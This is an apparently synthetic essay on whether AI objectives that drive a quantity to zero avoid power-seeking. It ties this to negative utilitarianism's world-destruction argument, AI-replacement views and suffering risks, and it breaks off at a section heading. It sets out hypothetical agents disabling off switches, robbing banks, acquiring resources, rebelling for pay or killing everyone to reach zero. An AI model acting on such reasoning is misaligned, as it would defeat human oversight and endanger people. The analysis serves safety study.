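# Do objectives that drive a quantity to zero avoid the pull towards power and drastic action?

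## The claim that an objective with a natural end point is safer

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions by how well they serve an objective, which is a result its designers want. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns objectives that can never be completed. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary system that ranks every possible future by how many paperclips it contains, and so could use all the metal and energy it can reach. One proposed remedy is to give agents objectives they can finish. Suffering, errors, pollution and unwanted side effects cannot fall below zero, and an agent that has brought one of them to zero seems to have no reason to keep acquiring resources.

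Whether the remedy works depends on distinctions that everyday words like "minimise" and "bounded" tend to obscure. A small example helps to make these distinctions clear.

### Scoring a reservoir

Suppose a water company puts an agent in charge of a reservoir and tells it to reduce contamination. In this example, the quantity to be reduced, Q, is the number of grams of contaminant in the water. Each day the agent picks an action, such as running the filters, ordering new ones or sending an inspector to the tannery upstream, and the reservoir moves from one state to another. A state describes everything that matters to the problem at a given moment.

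To choose between actions, the agent needs to rank their outcomes. A utility function ranks outcomes by giving better ones higher numbers. The obvious utility for this agent is minus Q, so ten grams score −10, one gram scores −1 and clean water scores 0.

Contamination lasts, though, and a single snapshot misses that. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes the usual model, in which the agent collects its score in instalments. At every time step it receives a reward that depends on its current state. A discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, shrinks the later instalments: tomorrow's reward counts for γ times as much as today's, the next day's for γ², and so on. For the reservoir the total is

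U = −(Q₀ + γQ₁ + γ²Q₂ + …)

With γ at 0.9, a reservoir that holds ten grams for ever has a utility of −100, and one that holds ten grams for five days and none afterwards has a utility of about −41. No plan can score above 0. Once the water is clean, each further day adds 0, the most any day can add.

In these models, an absorbing state is one that is never left once entered, and the standard example is permanent shutdown. The value of shutdown for the reservoir agent depends on what happens to the water afterwards. If the water stays clean without the agent, every later reward is zero and shutdown loses nothing. If the tannery goes on leaking, the losses continue with no one running the filters.

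### A floor under Q is a ceiling on utility

A floor-bounded objective is to make a quantity Q as small as possible, where Q cannot go below zero. Because utility is minus Q, the floor on Q sets a maximum on utility. It does not limit how badly things can go, since utility can fall as far as Q can rise.

The reservoir example happens to have a worst outcome too, because a reservoir can hold only so much contaminant. But if Q is the suffering of everyone who will ever live, there may be no worst outcome. Discounting solves this problem only partly. If Q never exceeds some level M on any day, total utility cannot fall below −M/(1−γ). But if Q doubles daily and γ is 0.9, each day's discounted loss is 1.8 times the previous day's, and total utility falls without limit.

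The ceiling also does not make the agent cautious, because an agent with utility −Q compares options only by their average contamination. If the alternative is 50 grams for certain, the agent declines a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of 10,000 grams and otherwise clean water, because the gamble averages 100 grams. It accepts a gamble with a 49 per cent chance of 100 grams and otherwise clean water, because that averages 49 grams, even though almost half the time it will end up with twice the contamination of the certain option.

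### Minimisers, maximisers and the designs in between

Minimising a quantity Q is mathematically the same as maximising −Q, because one plan has a lower average Q than another exactly when it has a higher average −Q. A proof about agents that maximise expected utility therefore applies to minimisers too.

Adding a constant to an objective doesn't change how it ranks outcomes either. If a tank always holds 1,000 litres, minimising the dirty litres is the same as maximising the clean litres, because the clean litres are 1,000 minus the dirty ones. If the total can vary, the two objectives can lead to different actions. Draining the tank leaves no dirty litres, while digging a second tank makes room for more clean ones. A maximising objective can also be rewritten as a minimising one. For example, an agent that maximises its wins in a ten-game chess match is minimising the number of games it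 doesn't win, which can't fall below zero.

An objective isn't necessarily safer because it minimises a quantity, even if that quantity has a lower bound. For example, let n be the number of paperclips in the world and let Q be 1/(1+n). Every extra paperclip brings Q closer to zero, but Q never reaches it, so an agent that minimises Q always has a reason to make more paperclips. An objective of this kind has a natural end point only if the agent can reach the lower bound.

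Four designs are worth keeping separate, and the reservoir has a version of each.

| Design | Objective in the water example | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded maximiser | As many litres of clean water as possible, anywhere, for ever | None |
| Bounded maximiser | The same litres, each worth less than the last, so that their total worth approaches 1 | 1, approached but never reached |
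| Minimiser | As few grams of contaminant as possible | 0, reached when Q is zero |
| Satisficer | Any plan that keeps the contaminant below 5 grams | A pass; all passes are equal |

Bounded maximisers have serious current advocates. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues for training AIs to value extra resources less and less, ideally along the curve u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how quickly the curve flattens. If α is 0.01, and the AI puts the chance of a successful rebellion at 50 per cent and the chance that humans honour a promised payment at 51 per cent, it would cooperate for about $394. That sum brings its utility to roughly 0.98, and 0.51 times 0.98 is just over the 0.5 that rebellion offers, however large the prize. An AI whose utility rose in a straight line with resources would want more than half the universe in exchange for not rebelling, even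 if it fully trusted the offer. The protection in this proposal comes from the flattening of the curve, which minus Q lacks because it rises in a straight line to its maximum of zero.

The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficer" for someone who settles for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* documents a research project, SatisfIA, that applies a related idea to AI by giving agents constraints to meet in place of a function to maximise. An agent told to keep contaminant below 5 grams could meet that constraint by filtering carefully or by draining the reservoir, and it may do either unless its designers add some way of choosing between acceptable plans. If they tell it to make meeting the constraint as likely as possible, they have built a bounded maximiser again, this time of a probability.

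### The pull towards power

An end point is supposed to prevent the behaviour described by instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with many different final goals would find the same means useful. Omohundro (2007) gave an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives*, published in 2008 in the proceedings of a conference on artificial general intelligence. He called these convergent tendencies "drives", meaning that a system will have them unless something explicitly counteracts them.

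Omohundro's favourite illustration is a chess robot. An unplugged robot can't play chess, so a robot that ranks futures by the chess played in them has a reason to stop people from unplugging it, even though nobody programmed it to value survival. Computing power and money would improve its play, so it has a reason to acquire them too. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) extended the argument to breaking into computers and robbing banks, since a utility function that is only about chess doesn't penalise either.

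A robot whose goal is to win as many games as possible has an open-ended objective. An article in Scientific American illustrates self-preservation with a robot whose only job is to fetch coffee. The errand has an obvious end, but until the coffee arrives the robot has an incentive to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off. A natural end point doesn't determine what the agent does before reaching it.

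Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalised the observation. He argued that several things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, across a wide range of goals and circumstances, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He listed self-preservation, protecting one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. For example, most people file a tax return for instrumental reasons, but we would not normally say they have a drive to do it.

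His argument for self-preservation applies to goals that extend some way into the future, even if they are limited, because an agent that still exists later can often help achieve them. He also allowed for exceptions. For instance, agents that lack easy ways of gathering resources may not find it worth the effort.

How strong the thesis has to be before anyone should worry is a separate matter, and Thorstad is useful on it. He separates three claims that the literature often runs together:

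- Goal Realization: certain things, power among them, would raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Legal authority over every factory upstream would surely help the reservoir agent keep the water clean. It doesn't follow that the agent would try to get that authority, or that it would overthrow a government to do so. Thorstad thinks the leading arguments fail to establish the catastrophic version, partly because agents usually have more than one goal. He remarks that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

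A pure minimiser has no such second set of values, because by definition its utility depends only on Q. No other value would keep it from a drastic plan that lowers Q, so if it is safe, the end point must be the reason.

### The argument for safety, premise by premise

The intuition behind this claim is that an agent stops seeking more of something once it has enough. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of oxygen. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough air to breathe do not stockpile canisters. The example clearly illustrates the hopeful view, although the supplement's answer to the question in its title is "Probably not".

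Milder versions of that view have defenders. *Bounded AI might be viable* proposes that developers give up unbounded optimisers that nobody can interrupt and look for a safer kind of AI that is still valuable enough to make up for the loss. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving an AI any unintended things it wants that are easy to provide, such as a high score on its tasks, as long as its developers do not catch it undermining their control. An AI that already receives nearly everything it could get has less to gain from a takeover. According to the post, this would not work for AIs vastly more powerful than humanity, and it does nothing about an ambitious goal that remains after the easily satisfied ones are met.

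None of these is quite the claim about floor-bounded objectives, which is bolder because it rests on the form of the objective alone. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. Maximisers are dangerous because there is always more for them to gain.
2. A floor-bounded objective reaches a point, Q = 0, at which nothing is left to gain.
3. An agent with nothing left to gain stops: it gathers no more resources and takes no more drastic action.
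4. So an agent with a floor-bounded objective is safer than a maximiser without a ceiling.

Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a precise form of the idea that there is "always more to gain". A utility function implies the use of every available joule of energy if, for every plan, there is a better plan that uses one joule more. The goal of making paperclips easily meets this condition. The hope is that the reservoir agent's goal no longer meets it once the water is clean, because no plan can improve on zero pollution.

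Proponents of instrumental convergence have never claimed that the pull towards power is universal. Arbital describes it as a default, and exempts agents that combine a task of limited size with a penalty on their impact. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists another exception, an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. That AI also minimises a quantity that can't fall below zero, but the quantity is the resources that other agents would accumulate. Contamination and suffering are different, because spending resources may be the best way to reduce them.

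The objections to the argument apply to different premises. The first premise includes the claim that the danger comes from endless gain, but there may be other sources of danger. Critics of negative utilitarianism, the family of moral views that gives all or most of the weight to reducing suffering, have long objected that the surest way to end suffering would be to kill everyone who can suffer. If they are right, a goal that can be completed can still lead to drastic action. The mathematical theorems on power-seeking are also relevant to this claim, because they cover agents whose rewards all lie within fixed limits.

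Other objections concern reaching zero. An agent with little power may never get Q that low. An agent that does may be unsure whether it has succeeded or whether Q will stay there. Bostrom raised that doubt about an agent with the modest goal of making a fixed number of paperclips. Experiments with trained systems also suggest that the recorded count could reach zero while some of what it was meant to count remains.

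The premise about stopping also has difficulties. Some agents would score best by ceasing to exist, and they might take drastic action to bring that about. When Q is the agent's own impact on the world, someone also has to define "stopping" by specifying which state of the world counts as no impact.

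## Does minimising suffering imply that the world should be destroyed?

Philosophers have argued over one floor-bounded objective, negative utilitarianism, since the 1950s. In its strict form, it holds that an act is right if no alternative would lead to less suffering, so Q is the total amount of suffering. The most common objection to the theory starts from the fact that Q is zero in a world with nobody in it.

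### The ruler with a painless weapon

The question arises from a view that the philosopher Karl Popper set out in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), his defence of liberal democracy. He held that a person in pain makes a direct moral appeal for help, whereas a person who is doing well has no similar claim to more happiness. He also denied that one person's pleasure can outweigh another's pain. He proposed aiming for "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all" instead of the greatest happiness for the greatest number. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* connects this idea to his preference for piecemeal reform, in which governments change one institution at a time, watch the results and adjust. Popper used misery as the criterion for deciding which problems to tackle first.

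R. N. Smart's note *Negative Utilitarianism* (*Mind*, 1958) gave the view its name and its best-known counterexample. Suppose a ruler controls a weapon that would destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. If the ruler doesn't use it, the people now alive will certainly suffer to some extent before they die. Using the weapon would therefore reduce suffering, so a negative utilitarian ruler would have a duty to use it. Smart expected his readers to find this wicked. He also argued that, under the theory, a painless murder would benefit the victim, and even a painful one might, because most people will suffer more from future toothache and illness than they would from being stabbed in the back.

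Popper listed two principles besides reducing suffering: tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny. The ruler, whom Smart called a "benevolent world-exploder", seems to violate both. Smart replied that tyranny is bad because it leads to misery in the long run, and no misery could follow if the world were destroyed.

According to Toby Ord in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), Popper conceded that the world should be destroyed if minimising suffering were the criterion of right action, but said he had meant it only as a rule of thumb for public policy. Magnus Vinding disputes that Popper meant only a rule of thumb, since Popper called the fight against suffering a duty (*Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*, Center for Reducing Suffering, 2022). Ord and Vinding agree that Popper was not a utilitarian. R. N. Smart's brother, J. J. C. Smart, agreed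 too, and thought it would be uncharitable to attribute negative utilitarianism to Popper (*Negative utilitarianism*, 1989).

The ruler example therefore probably doesn't apply to Popper, but it does apply to anyone who makes suffering the sole criterion. In *The world destruction argument*, Simon Knutsson (2019) traces the argument to a 1955 Swedish book by Ingemar Hedenius, who raised it against his own view that no good can make up for certain evils.

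### The premises and what it costs to reject them

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suffering is the only thing that makes one outcome better or worse than another.
2. An empty world contains no suffering.
3. So no populated world is better than an empty one, and any populated world with some suffering in it is worse.
4. We ought to bring about the best outcome available.
5. So anyone who could empty the world ought to do it, unless they could remove all suffering and leave people alive.

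The third step follows because Q cannot fall below zero. A populated paradise with no suffering would tie with the empty world at zero, and if one inhabitant had a mild headache, the paradise would score worse. The argument also doesn't depend on a painless weapon. If killing everyone violently caused 10 units of suffering and the rest of history would otherwise contain 10,000, it would still reduce the total.

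Most critics reject the first premise. R. N. Smart did so when he suggested that a utilitarian could condemn the ruler by pointing to the happiness in the lives destroyed. Ord strengthens the objection by imagining a utopia full of love and excitement, where nobody suffers. Some threat would reduce its inhabitants to a life whose only pleasures are the mild ones of muzak and potatoes. If only suffering counts, you have no reason to prevent this, even if you could do so without giving anything up.

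Once happiness counts, however, we have to decide how much suffering it can outweigh. Traditional utilitarians believe that enough happiness can outweigh any amount of suffering. Vinding, drawing on the writer Teo Ajantaival, points out that, on this view, creating vast amounts of extreme suffering would be a net benefit if it made enough very happy individuals even happier.

Knutsson keeps the first premise and defends it by denying that any experience is better than neutral. He writes that when he examines his own experiences, including major accomplishments, he finds relief and sometimes excitement, but nothing above neutral. If he is right, the ruler destroys nothing of positive value, and the utopians are better off than the potato-eaters only if the potato-eaters are bored or dissatisfied. Many people would describe their own lives differently. Knutsson thinks they classify experiences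 differently, and does not rely on their being bad at introspection. He is unsure what more anyone can say to settle the disagreement. His defence therefore offers little to persuade someone who does not already share the premise.

The second premise is hard to deny if Q measures only pain. It is less obvious if Q also includes the frustration of people's wishes, since killing people frustrates most of their wishes. The world would also have to stay empty, and sentient life could evolve again. This is one of several practical reasons a minimiser of suffering might have for not destroying the world.

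Someone who accepts the earlier premises can still reject the fourth, consequentialism, which holds that outcomes alone decide what is right. Philosophers such as Clark Wolf and Jamie Mayerfeld, whom Vinding cites, give suffering special weight alongside other values that would forbid destroying the world. They have to accept that it is sometimes wrong to do what would prevent the most suffering, and they need to explain where the prohibition comes from and when it can be overridden.

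A gentler alternative keeps the consequentialist test for acts but advises people not to apply it in daily life, on the grounds that those who follow ordinary moral rules usually do more good than those who calculate consequences. Knutsson argues convincingly that this doesn't solve the problem. Destroying the world would still be the right act if it minimised suffering, and it would be useful for at least some people, such as a president or dictator, to be prepared to do it. And if people should ever calculate consequences, they should do so when the stakes are this high.

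### Versions that give happiness some weight

Few people hold the strict theory. Ord distinguishes four versions by how much happiness counts. To see how they differ, we can compare an empty world with a future that has 100 units of happiness and 40 units of suffering. The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has such a scale.

| Version | How happiness counts | Is the empty world better? |
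|---|---|---|
| Absolute, or strict | Not at all | Yes, because 0 beats −40 |
| Lexical | Only as a tie-breaker between outcomes with equal suffering | Yes, and it would still be better if the suffering were one pinprick |
| Lexical threshold | It can outweigh suffering, but only up to some depth or amount | Only if some of the suffering passes the threshold |
| Weak | It can outweigh suffering, but suffering counts for more | At a weight of 2, no (100 − 80 = 20); at a weight of 3, yes (100 − 120 = −20) |

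The lexical version improves on the strict one only in a world without suffering, where happiness can break ties between outcomes. In Ord's example, someone in utopia pricks a thumb on a rose thorn, and the pleasure of smelling the rose more than makes up for it. On the lexical view, we should still reduce everyone to a life of muzak and potatoes if that were the only way to avoid the prick.

The weak version ranks outcomes by H − wS, where H is happiness, S is suffering and w is the weight on suffering, which is greater than 1. Unlike an objective that only drives suffering to zero, it has no ceiling, because more happiness always raises the total. It ranks an empty world higher only if wS would otherwise exceed H, so the case for destruction depends on how much suffering the future holds. A traditional utilitarian makes the same calculation with w set to 1.

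Ord thinks the weak view has a deeper fault. To say that suffering counts for more, we need a common scale on which a unit of suffering equals a unit of happiness. If the scale measures moral importance, the units already count equally and the view becomes traditional utilitarianism. If it measures how much each unit changes a person's well-being, the view can require what is worse for everybody. Suppose everyone would gladly accept 5 units of suffering for 10 units of happiness, and suffering has ten times the moral weight. The trade then scores 10 − 50 = −40, so the view implies that we ought to stop people from making it.

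Knutsson (2016) replied that the scale can be built in other ways. One could count just-noticeable differences in how a person feels, and then hold that a unit of suffering is worse for that person than a unit of happiness is good. The forbidden trade would then be bad for the people who make it. This restores coherence, but anyone who defends it has to hold that people who think such trades are good for them are mistaken.

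Knutsson also doubts that everyday life contains many such trade-offs. Ord mentions going to the gym and sprinting for a bus to reach the theatre, but exercise may involve no real suffering, and it prevents some suffering later. Knutsson's clearer example is a person who lets a medical company make them ill for money, and spends the money on champagne instead of a decent sparkling wine. He thinks it is reasonable to call that a mistake.

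The threshold version attracts more sympathy, because many people feel that no quantity of pleasure could make up for the worst torture. Ord objects to it on grounds of continuity, using a series of pains that runs from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. If no step makes things infinitely worse, a million people in agony are only finitely many times as bad as one pinprick. A happy year can outweigh a pinprick, so enough happiness can outweigh the agony. Believers in a threshold must therefore accept a strange jump somewhere, either in how bad suffering is or in how much value happiness can add.

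Knutsson answers that the boundary may be vague, like the one between bald and not bald, and that one needn't call anything "infinitely" worse. He adds that the value of happiness might level off. If all the happiness in the world could never be worth more than 1 million units, it could outweigh 500,000 units of suffering but not 2 million.

Total suffering keeps growing with the population, but that cap limits how much of it happiness can offset. If one person in a thousand suffers a single unit, a population of a billion contains 1 million units of suffering, which is the most that any amount of happiness can offset. A larger population with the same proportions would be worse than an empty world, however well the other 999 in each thousand lived.

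### A proof that some suffering is too bad to outweigh

The threshold view might look like a position that only people with negative utilitarian sympathies would adopt. Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives it from principles that make no mention of giving suffering extra weight. He compares populations by the lives people lead. Call a life "tortured" if it is one of unrelieved agony, and "lousy" if it falls just short of being worth living. His two main premises are these:

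- Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lousy lives.
- However many excellent lives we add to a population, the addition makes things worse if enough lousy lives come with it.

He adds three structural assumptions: that any two populations can be compared; that if population A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C; and that people whom a choice doesn't affect make no difference to the ranking.

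Suppose that one tortured life were no worse than some number k of lousy lives. Then two tortured lives would be no worse than 2k lousy ones, three no worse than 3k, and so on. That contradicts the first premise, so a single tortured life must be worse than any number of lousy lives.

By the second premise, however many excellent lives we add, there is some number of lousy lives that would make the whole addition bad. A single tortured life is worse than all of those lousy lives together, so replacing them with it makes the addition even worse. Therefore, no number of excellent lives can compensate for adding one tortured life.

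The future will almost certainly contain someone whose life is that bad, and it would then be better if nobody else ever came to exist. Mogensen gives two reasons why this is less damaging than the ruler example. First, the threshold might be misery so extreme that perhaps nobody will ever reach it. Second, his conclusion is about which populations are better, not what anyone should do, so there may be independent reasons to preserve humanity. Ending births would also prevent the additional lives without any killing.

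He examines what we would have to give up to reject the result, but does not claim that we should accept it. He cannot take seriously giving up transitivity, the second structural assumption. Giving up the third would mean that research on ancient Egypt could bear on whether to have children, an example he borrows from the philosopher Derek Parfit.

He finds it plausible that some populations are not comparable, but this makes little difference because the proof still works with some larger number of tortured lives in place of one. He cites an estimate of 10²⁸ expected future people. If that estimate is right and the larger number is ten billion, a one in 10¹⁸ chance of each person living a tortured life is enough to expect that many such lives.

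The remaining option is to reject one of the main premises. Someone who rejects the first can hold that enough lousy lives are worse than ten billion lives of agony, a view many philosophers find repugnant. Someone who rejects the second has to say that some lives are good enough to justify any number of lousy ones. Mogensen describes a theory with that result, in which each life has one score for deep matters such as autonomy and meaning, and another for trivial pleasures and pains. In its simplest form, any gain in the score for deep matters outweighs any loss in the other.

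How we judge the present world could depend on the same choice. About 20 billion chickens are alive at any time. If their lives are slightly short of worth living, the second premise makes it much easier for those lives, together with the lives of far more numerous wild animals, to outweigh the best human lives.

### When killing adds to what the theory minimises

Other views change what Q measures. In *Exit Duty Generator* (2023), Matti Häyry notes that some recent accounts define ill-being as having unsatisfied preferences. Most people strongly prefer to go on living, so killing them adds to Q. Knutsson uses a similar idea against Ord's claim that a negative utilitarian must think murder is great for the victim. A 25-year-old with many plans may lose more by dying at 30 than at 85, even if happiness counts for nothing, because an early death disrupts the projects that make up her life.

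This blocks the inference that painless killing benefits the victim, but it doesn't clearly block the case for destroying the world. Everyone now alive will die anyway and leave some wishes unfulfilled. Killing all of them today, about eight billion people, adds to Q the extra frustration of dying early rather than later. It also prevents every disappointment of later generations, and for a minimiser, a wish that nobody forms is as good as one that comes true. If the future population is large enough, an empty world still has the lowest Q.

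In his own theory, Häyry recognises two independent and equally important basic needs: not to suffer, and to direct one's own life. He asks whether something frustrates an agent's basic needs, whether the agent is autonomous and whether the agent accepts the frustration. If the agent doesn't accept it and can't avert it alone, others have a provisional duty to help. If helping would frustrate someone else's basic needs, he refers the case to a wider ethical inquiry instead of adding up the totals.

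He tests this on a Big Red Button that would make humankind disappear in an instant. He argues that continued existence frustrates human needs, but humankind as a whole accepts it, so nobody has a duty to press the button. In his view, dissenters may end their own lives, but not the lives of others. If everybody agreed to let the species die out, the decision would be rational, though still not a duty. He is less sure about animals, but suggests that their instinct to survive deserves some of the respect owed to a considered choice.

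The second need does not by itself block the conclusion that the world should be destroyed. If one added frustrated autonomy to suffering and minimised the sum, pressing the button would again be the best option, because an empty world contains no frustrated autonomy either. Häyry avoids this conclusion by refusing to add and compare the two, a constraint he openly describes as coming from outside utilitarianism. His treatment of humankind as a single agent that accepts its own troubles is also questionable. When he discusses having children, he counts the future child's frustrations separately from the parents' wishes and leaves the case undecided. Consistency seems to require treating extinction the same way. That would still not create a duty to press the button, but it would leave open a question on which he gives a firm verdict.

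### Killing everyone in order to replace them

Critics of negative utilitarianism often favour some other form of utilitarianism. Knutsson's main argument is that they cannot justifiably cite world destruction as their reason for this preference. Traditional utilitarianism counts happiness and suffering equally, and holds that an act is right if no alternative would lead to a greater total of happiness minus suffering. Suppose someone could kill all humans, or all sentient beings on Earth, and replace them with genetically modified beings, brains in vats or sentient machines. If this would lead to a slightly greater total than any alternative, the theory implies that killing everyone would be right, even if the present world were a paradise without any suffering.

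The objection dates back to at least 1984, when the philosopher Dale Jamieson wrote that many of his colleagues had rejected total utilitarianism partly because it seemed to allow killing everyone painlessly, provided that equally happy people replaced them. Knutsson remarks that philosophers have barely mentioned this argument since, though they still cite the one about the ruler.

Three outcomes show where the theories part.

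| Outcome | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present beings live on | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| A larger population replaces them | 300 | 90 | 210 |
| Empty world | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Traditional utilitarianism ranks replacement best and the empty world worst, while strict negative utilitarianism ranks them the other way round. If emptying the world isn't possible and the choice is between the first two rows, the traditional theory requires killing everyone and the negative theory forbids it.

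This is also a reply to critics who say that the traditional theory requires killing everyone in fewer situations. Each theory requires it in some cases where the other does not, and Knutsson points out that nobody has explained how to count possible situations. In a related defence, J. J. C. Smart wrote in 1989 that a classical utilitarian could be a world-exploder only if he was a pessimist who thought sentient beings more miserable than happy. That is roughly true when nobody would replace those killed, since the expected total wellbeing of the future then has to be negative. But an optimist can also favour killing everyone if their replacements would have more wellbeing in total.

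A critic may say instead that replacement will never be a real option. In *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973), J. J. C. Smart considered whether replacing most humans with a bigger population of contented sheep and pigs would increase happiness, but said the question could never become a live issue. Knutsson replies that destruction without replacement is hard to achieve too. Nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and a pathogen that killed everyone would be extremely difficult to make. He regards advanced AI as one of the more feasible causes of human extinction, but it might well create many more sentient beings as it spread. He claims only that neither theory is obviously more likely to call for killing everyone in practice, and such speculation can't support a much stronger conclusion.

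The better defence of the traditional theory is that replacement leaves something good behind. The Swedish utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö has imagined humans giving way to wiser and happier successors, and eventually to a sky full of blissful robots, although he does not propose killing anyone to bring this about. Knutsson answers that killing to prevent harm, such as putting down an injured animal or shooting someone who is about to commit murder, is among the least objectionable kinds of killing. Killing to create happy strangers can't be defended as preventing harm.

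Those comparisons don't fit the ruler very well. The injured animal benefits from a quick death, and the gunman is a threat to others. Most of the ruler's victims are neither in agony nor threatening anyone, and they want to live. A negative utilitarian can reply that each of them has some suffering ahead, but that reply assumes the theory in dispute.

On the narrower question, Knutsson's case is strong. Someone who objects to killing everyone has no good reason to move from negative to traditional utilitarianism, because both theories permit it whenever it would give the best total. Someone who thinks killing is wrong for reasons that don't depend on totals can reject both. Knutsson deliberately leaves aside the complaint that negative utilitarians give happiness too little weight. Much of the discomfort with the ruler comes from that complaint, because the empty world contains nothing anyone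 could care about, while Tännsjö's sky contains something they could.

The replacement argument has since moved from philosophy journals into AI policy. *Suicidal Compassion*, a September 2026 commentary in AI Frontiers, claims that many people who build AI lean towards total utilitarianism. If AIs were sentient and could get more well-being than humans from the same resources, the essay argues, the theory would favour giving them everything. It quotes a paper by the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who expect total well-being to be far greater in the long run in a world of "digital super-beneficiaries". The same paper describes a compromise that leaves humans 0.01 per cent of resources.

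The essay uses Jamieson's reasoning, with AIs as the replacements. Its evidence about actual people is much weaker. It relies on an estimate by one researcher, Andrew Critch, that about 10 per cent of AI professionals would accept human extinction because AI will be morally superior, and on the friendships and marriages of people at AI companies. It concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction. It cites Tom Davidson's suggestion that AI takeover might be better than human takeover, but he was comparing AI takeover with rule by a single person.

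### What makes an empty world the best outcome

Total utilitarianism has no natural end point, since there could always be more happiness, but it can still justify killing everyone. Drastic action therefore doesn't depend on Q having a floor. Total utilitarianism and minimising suffering both rank whole worlds by a single total and give no weight to whether the people already in them survive. AI Frontiers recommends an alternative it calls Eigenism, which differs from both because it weights concern for others by how closely connected they are to oneself.

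Traditional utilitarians would choose an empty world over one whose total wellbeing is negative, but not over a good one. Strict negative utilitarians would choose it over any world that contains suffering, even a single pinprick, because they give no positive value to anything else in that world.

Defining Q as suffering plus any shortfall in happiness below 100 units removes that preference and keeps the floor at zero. In the table, letting present beings live on now scores 40, replacement scores 90 and the empty world scores 100, so a minimiser would leave everyone alive. But if another population could have 100 units of happiness and 39 of suffering, its Q would be 39, and the minimiser would kill everyone to make room for it.

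## What an agent that minimises suffering would do with limited power

The ruler in Smart's example has a weapon that kills everyone painlessly and cannot fail. Real people who want to minimise suffering can only choose acts that might go wrong, and they live among billions of people who want different things. The writers who have thought most about that position advise against trying to end the world. Only some of their reasons would also apply to a far more powerful agent, because the others depend on having little power.

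These writers care strongly about suffering. In *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding (2020) writes that he came to place the reduction of extreme suffering far above happiness, meaning, knowledge and love, after resisting that conclusion for a long time.

Realism doesn't automatically favour restraint, either. A paradise spoiled by one pinprick is as artificial as the painless weapon, and *The Pinprick Argument*, an essay from BLTC Research, points out that real suffering can be so dreadful that some victims are prepared to kill themselves. Doing nothing would let such suffering continue, so anyone arguing for restraint has to show that trying to empty the world would probably make things worse.

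### If the attempt is incomplete or fails

Suppose first that humans died out and other animals survived. In Reducing Suffering's *Strategic Considerations for Moral Antinatalists*, the writer Brian Tomasik argues that violence and starvation would continue, and that wild animals would probably endure more of both. Humans take up room that wild animals would otherwise fill. They are also the only species that might one day learn to help those animals, a point Knutsson credits to Vinding. Tomasik is objecting to the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which asks people to stop having children and hopes that human extinction would return the planet to something like the Garden of Eden.

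Killing every sentient being on Earth would avoid this problem, but beings that suffer could evolve again. A later civilisation might then settle other planets, and nobody knows whether it would cause more suffering than ours. But Knutsson also mentions that Earth might become uninhabitable before such a civilisation had time to appear.

An attempt could also fail. Suppose the future holds 100 units of suffering if the agent does nothing, none if the attempt succeeds and 300 if it fails. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected suffering is 300(1 − p), which is less than 100 only if p is above two-thirds. The anonymously written *Negative Utilitarianism FAQ* gives reasons to expect a failed attempt to increase suffering. War or the collapse of civilisation might only postpone the settlement of space, and the people who eventually settled it might care less about suffering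 than people do now. The FAQ also recommends a strong presumption against irreversible decisions, since new discoveries about pain and pleasure might change what even a negative utilitarian wants.

### Futures that are worse than an empty one

The larger stakes lie in the far future. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as the risk of severe suffering on a scale vastly greater than all the suffering on Earth so far. They cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a trillion of those minds were in agony, ten trillion minds would be suffering around that star.

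Such an outcome wouldn't require cruelty. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour, and it may be the simplest way to do so. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans, might need huge numbers of worker programs. If pain made them work well and the superintelligence didn't care about their suffering, it could build them to feel pain. Tomasik calls such programs "suffering subroutines". An AI might also study evolution or human psychology by running simulations detailed enough to be conscious, which would then suffer as the original humans and animals did.

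Sotala and Gloor also report reasons for doubt. One is that people tend to be lazy rather than evil, so cheaper technology could end practices such as factory farming. Another is that civilisations with even a slight preference for happiness might create enough of it to outweigh the suffering, although this would not reassure someone who thinks happiness cannot outweigh any suffering. The size of the risk also depends on which programs can suffer. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-awareness, most worker programs may not suffer.

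These possibilities are central to the *Negative Utilitarianism FAQ*'s case against extinction. It argues that the difference in suffering between no future and a decent future is much smaller than the difference between a decent future and one that goes terribly wrong. Suppose the three futures contain 0, 1 and 1,000 units of suffering. Replacing the decent future with no future prevents 1 unit. Moving one percentage point of probability from the terrible future to the decent one prevents about 10 on average. A small group with little hope of preventing all future life should therefore try to make the future safer, which many other people also want.

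That advice depends on what the group can do. If the terrible future has a 10 per cent chance and the decent one 90 per cent, the expected suffering is about 101 units. An agent that could reliably prevent both futures would prevent all of it.

### Rescue missions and the spread of suffering

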